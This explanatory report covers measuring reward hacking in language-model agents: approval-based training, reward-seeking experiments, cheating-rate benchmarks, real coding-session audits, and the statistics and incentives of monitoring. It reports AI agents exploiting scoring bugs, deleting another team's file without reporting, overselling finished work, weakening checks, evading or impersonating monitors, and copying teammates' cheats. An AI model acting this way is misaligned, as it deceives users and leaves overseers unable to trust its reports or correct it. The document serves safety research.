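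They describe six ways to construct approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe. Their main experiments used the second.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Misses good steps that the overseer doesn't understand |
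| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | May predict that a hack will pay off without revealing that it is a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Has almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The real outcome | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

Even unaided human forecasts can make approval depend on outcomes. Filan, building on an argument by Richard Ngo, imagines an agent that sets up an unusual company. The overseer won't approve if they can't see how the company would make money, or if they see that it would do so dishonestly. But if they correctly predict the profit and miss the dishonesty, they reward the first step of the hack. Lindner agrees that MONA fails in this case. He thinks people will seldom predict a result this well while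 misunderstanding its cause, though he accepts that prediction markets could. He has no general method for preventing outcomes from influencing approval.

In Camera Dropbox, Heath tested approval learned from data. He trained one classifier to estimate the chance of intended behaviour and another the chance of hacking, then used the difference as approval. His best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath says that longer training could bring back either competence or hacking. His classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, whereas one of MONA's main attractions is that nobody has to recognise the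 hack.

### Whether developers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They designed it for later systems whose plans people might not understand. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, rejects it for such systems mainly because he doubts it can make them capable enough. The MONA experiments can't settle this, since none involved training an agent to do something its overseers found difficult.

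Lindner and Byrnes both point out that chatbot training based on ratings of single replies already resembles MONA. Byrnes thinks this limits the incentive to seek power over the long term. He sees some of the same protection in newer training that rewards automatically checked answers, although models trained that way have often lied and cheated. He warns that developers may give up this protection for more capability.

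## Measuring misalignment in language-model agents at scale

Under MONA, an overseer scores every step an agent takes, but developers who train language models on long tasks usually let the agent finish and then score the result automatically with tests and model graders. Tests are programs that check the result, for example by running the agent's code on inputs with known answers. Model graders are other language models that read the work and score it. People write the tests and the graders' instructions, but they can read only a small share of the runs, where a run is one trajectory from the user's request to the agent's last action.

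### Why people rarely score long tasks

Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two clips of a robot. Suppose someone needs half an hour to judge a coding agent's run properly, and training uses 100,000 runs. One person would need 50,000 hours to read them all, or about 25 years of full-time work. Tests can often check each run in seconds. Epoch AI notes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can easily verify the answers, and that progress may have been slower elsewhere.

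METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long these tasks have become. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

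The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But people differ widely in how long they take on tasks, and a systematic error as large as that spread would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Human timings are scarce because they are expensive. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

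Work without checkable answers is harder to score and harder to train on. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for training because a developer who has no test for a task would probably use a model grader, and scoring arguments is the kind of work such a grader does. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

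Small quirks in a model grader can spread to other models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, OpenAI trained new models on their outputs, and several models became fixated on the creatures.

Tests have a different weakness. They check the result but not how the agent reached it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that by June 2025, models were exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

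### Following the grader or the developer

A model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward behaves identically to one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Good behaviour on graded tasks therefore cannot distinguish the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguish them by changing what a model believes about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that those beliefs change what it does.

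The main experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on a different set of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model followed the leadership's preferences, the first copy would break the promise less often than the second. If it followed the grader's, the first copy would break the promise more often. If it ignored both, the two copies would break it equally often.

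The team used training documents because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can reveal to the model that it is being tested. When they did state it in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

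| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the growth in the gap. The gap is more informative than either percentage alone, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before. This drop probably occurred because all the documents cover honesty.

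A second experiment makes it less likely that the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better. In 14 coding evaluations, the documents described the grader, users and developers as having different preferences on harmless matters, such as whether to use double quotes. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. When the documents set users against developers instead, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little, though better absorption should have strengthened that tendency too.

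Højmark and colleagues also compared two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. They do not show that models increasingly reason about graders in writing, since a model can act on a belief without stating it. On another set of tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single training run of an older model, before any safety training. The method also requires retraining the model, so outside evaluators cannot use it on a closed model without the developer's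 help.

### Cheating rates in current models

Outsiders can count how often a released model cheats. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published by TechRadar on 6 December, covers one such count. It draws on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

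*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes test scenarios that cover 11 environments. The testers repeat each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

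The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with the Claude and Grok figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
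| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. This compares developers at one moment, so it does not show how much any of them has improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Comparing the rates with those earlier results does not show how much any developer has improved either, because the tasks were different, and harder or more tempting tasks can produce more cheating from the same model.

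An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 20% / 25 = 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work would want to know which pattern a model follows.

The wording of a task also affects how often a model cheats. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an earlier version of Astra that he was evaluating its ability to play chess. In all 20 games, it used a chess program available on the computer and never disclosed this. After he added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, it used the program in none of five games. Five games are too few to show that the problem is gone, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still play five games honestly about one time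 in 20. But they do show that much of the original figure depended on how the model interpreted one phrase. Clearer instructions don't always help. MIRI lists an experiment in which 80% of runs involved reward hacking with the original prompt, and 95% did after the researchers asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

A low rate therefore has at least two explanations. The developer may have trained the model on a better objective, or the model may have become better at recognising what an evaluator will check. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from memorising them but not from recognising that a task looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that behaves well only to please graders should behave worse once it believes graders reward something else.

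The benchmark's single-agent rate may also understate the rate for agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the cheat was labelled as accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

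### User reports and real coding sessions

Benchmarks cover only the failures their designers thought of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects user complaints instead. The site gathers public posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and a language model sorts them into 14 categories of misbehaviour. The published set contains 3,607 incidents, excluding posts from X and any report the model labelled with less than 90% confidence.

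Overeagerness appears in 43% of the reports, destructive actions in 17% and reward hacking in only 6%. A report can have several labels, and 43% have the catch-all label "other misalignment", so the specific categories miss much of what users describe. The classifier rated 41% of the incidents negligible and 3.4% (121 incidents) severe. The site describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events".

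The collection is useful for discovering kinds of failure, and users often write after seeing the consequences, so they have hindsight that raters of a fresh answer lack. But it cannot show how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the reports or what share of incidents users reported. With 100 million sessions, the failure rate would be about one in 28,000 if users reported every incident, but 3.6% if they reported one in a thousand. The share of reports in each category is also an unreliable guide to all incidents, because a user notices a deleted database but may never discover that an agent weakened a test.

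Measuring the rate of misalignment requires examining a known number of sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. A model judge checked the sessions for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making the work look more complete or certain than it is. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted the integration tests, although it had deleted one it could not convert. Monitor evasion means weakening checks on the agent's work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

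| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The two columns differ enough that quoting a single rate for coding agents in general would be misleading. The difference could come from the users, the projects or the models, and Zhang cautions that each model ran on a different, non-random part of the data. Transluce's near-zero figures also help check the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good sessions for severe overselling, it would have flagged about 36 of the 3,627. It flagged about four, so its false-alarm rate was probably much lower than 1%, at least on sessions like those.

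### Looking for one bad run in 1,000

A rare failure can still be serious. In July 2026, in an incident Zhang also mentions, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anyone looking for such behaviour by reading runs needs to know how many to read.

If a share p of runs is bad and the runs are independent, the chance of finding no bad run among n is

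P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 300, this is 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. Someone who reads 300 runs and finds nothing wrong would have found nothing wrong 74% of the time even at that failure rate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run, they would need to read

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

runs. At half an hour each, this takes about 1,500 hours. As a rule of thumb, finding nothing in n runs rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean runs rule out rates above 1%.

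Detecting an improvement takes even more runs. If an old model fails in 2 of every 1,000 runs on average and a new one fails in 1, a tester would need about 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The formula assumes that runs go wrong independently of one another. Vaid's results show why they may not. In his networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the extreme case, 300 runs might come from 30 teams of ten in which either everyone cheats or nobody does. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and the chance of missing the problem rises from 74% to 97%.

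### When most flags are false

Model graders can read far more runs than people can, but they make mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good, so it raises

0.9 × 100 = 90 correct flags

0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false flags

Only 90 of 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Reporting the share of flagged runs as the failure rate would give 1.1%, eleven times the true figure.

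About 95% of the same grader's flags would be correct on a model that cheats as often as Gemini 4 Hydrogen, compared with about 42% on one that cheats as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If a grader's error rates stay fixed, its flags become less reliable as models cheat less often.

A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

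Here this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. But if the tester believes the false alarm rate is 1.05% when it is really 1%, the estimate falls to 0.00044, less than half that. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate.

People can instead read the transcripts of all 1,089 flagged runs, which is feasible and removes the false alarms. A second language-model grader could do some of this work. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 89% of the runs flagged by both would be bad. But two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.

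None of this finds the ten bad runs that the grader missed. They are among 98,911 unflagged runs, and someone would have to read about 25,600 of these to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this search by building loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. The resulting counts are dependable for the planted loopholes but are weak evidence about other kinds of cheating.

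*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested how well real graders detect cheating by comparing model judges, extra hidden tests and a check for edited test files with human review, on programming problems that made cheating easy. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder, as Hoang's chess games suggest, because people may disagree about whether the agent cheated, and a more accurate grader cannot resolve that disagreement.

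### A penalty for getting caught

Developers who find cheating may want to subtract a penalty whenever a monitor detects it. Suppose completing the task earns R and a detected violation costs P. Without breaking any rule, the agent completes the task with probability p. A violation raises this to q, and the monitor catches it with probability d. The expected returns are

honest: pR

violation: qR − dP

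so the violation has the higher return when

(q − p)R > dP

With R = 1, P = 5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, honest work returns 0.6. A violation that the monitor catches half the time returns 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6, but one that it catches 2% of the time returns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The penalty therefore discourages obvious violations but still leaves hidden ones with a higher return than honest work. The monitor detects less cheating than before whether the agent starts working honestly or hides its violations.

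A larger penalty lowers the threshold, as a larger crash penalty did for the cars. With P = 50, the agent gains only from violations that the monitor catches less than 0.6% of the time. But monitors also flag honest work. If they do so with probability f, the condition becomes

(q − p)R > (d − f)P

With f = 1% and P = 50, honest work returns only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and at any penalty above 60 the agent does better by refusing every task. If the monitor flags a violation no more often than honest work, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Slow detection makes deterrence harder because discounting shrinks a late penalty.

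Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, also warn that, in practice, a monitor that works early in training can later fail to detect bad behavior. They cite earlier research in which models trained against a judge learned to cheat too subtly for it to notice, or to impersonate it.

The best reply is that the inequality identifies the policy with the highest return, which training may not produce. Because a neural network doesn't learn about each violation separately, penalising the ones a monitor can see may make it less likely to break any rule, including those nobody checks. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries, so if the penalty suppresses cheating early on, the agent may never discover the forms of cheating that the monitor can't see. The low rates for some models on Gray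 Swan's private scenarios fit this account.

They also fit the less comfortable explanation. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in particular situations. Measuring the gap between their two copies before and after penalty training would be a better test than counting violations. The gap should shrink if the penalties taught the model a general reluctance to cheat, because its behaviour would depend less on what it believes about the grader, but it should stay the same or grow if they taught the model what the monitor checks.

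Developers can also try to remove the gain from cheating. If a violation does not make the reward more likely (q = p), even a small chance of detection favours honest work. Fixing the tests removes the gain from known loopholes, and MONA removes it from cheats that need several steps.

Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without a penalty. When the monitor flags a run, training confines what the model learns from that run to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes afterwards. A flag does not lower the agent's reward, so the agent has less incentive to evade the monitor. In their experiments, removing those parameters could also prevent cheats the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors, and it is unknown whether it would work on an agent with a 27-hour time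 horizon.
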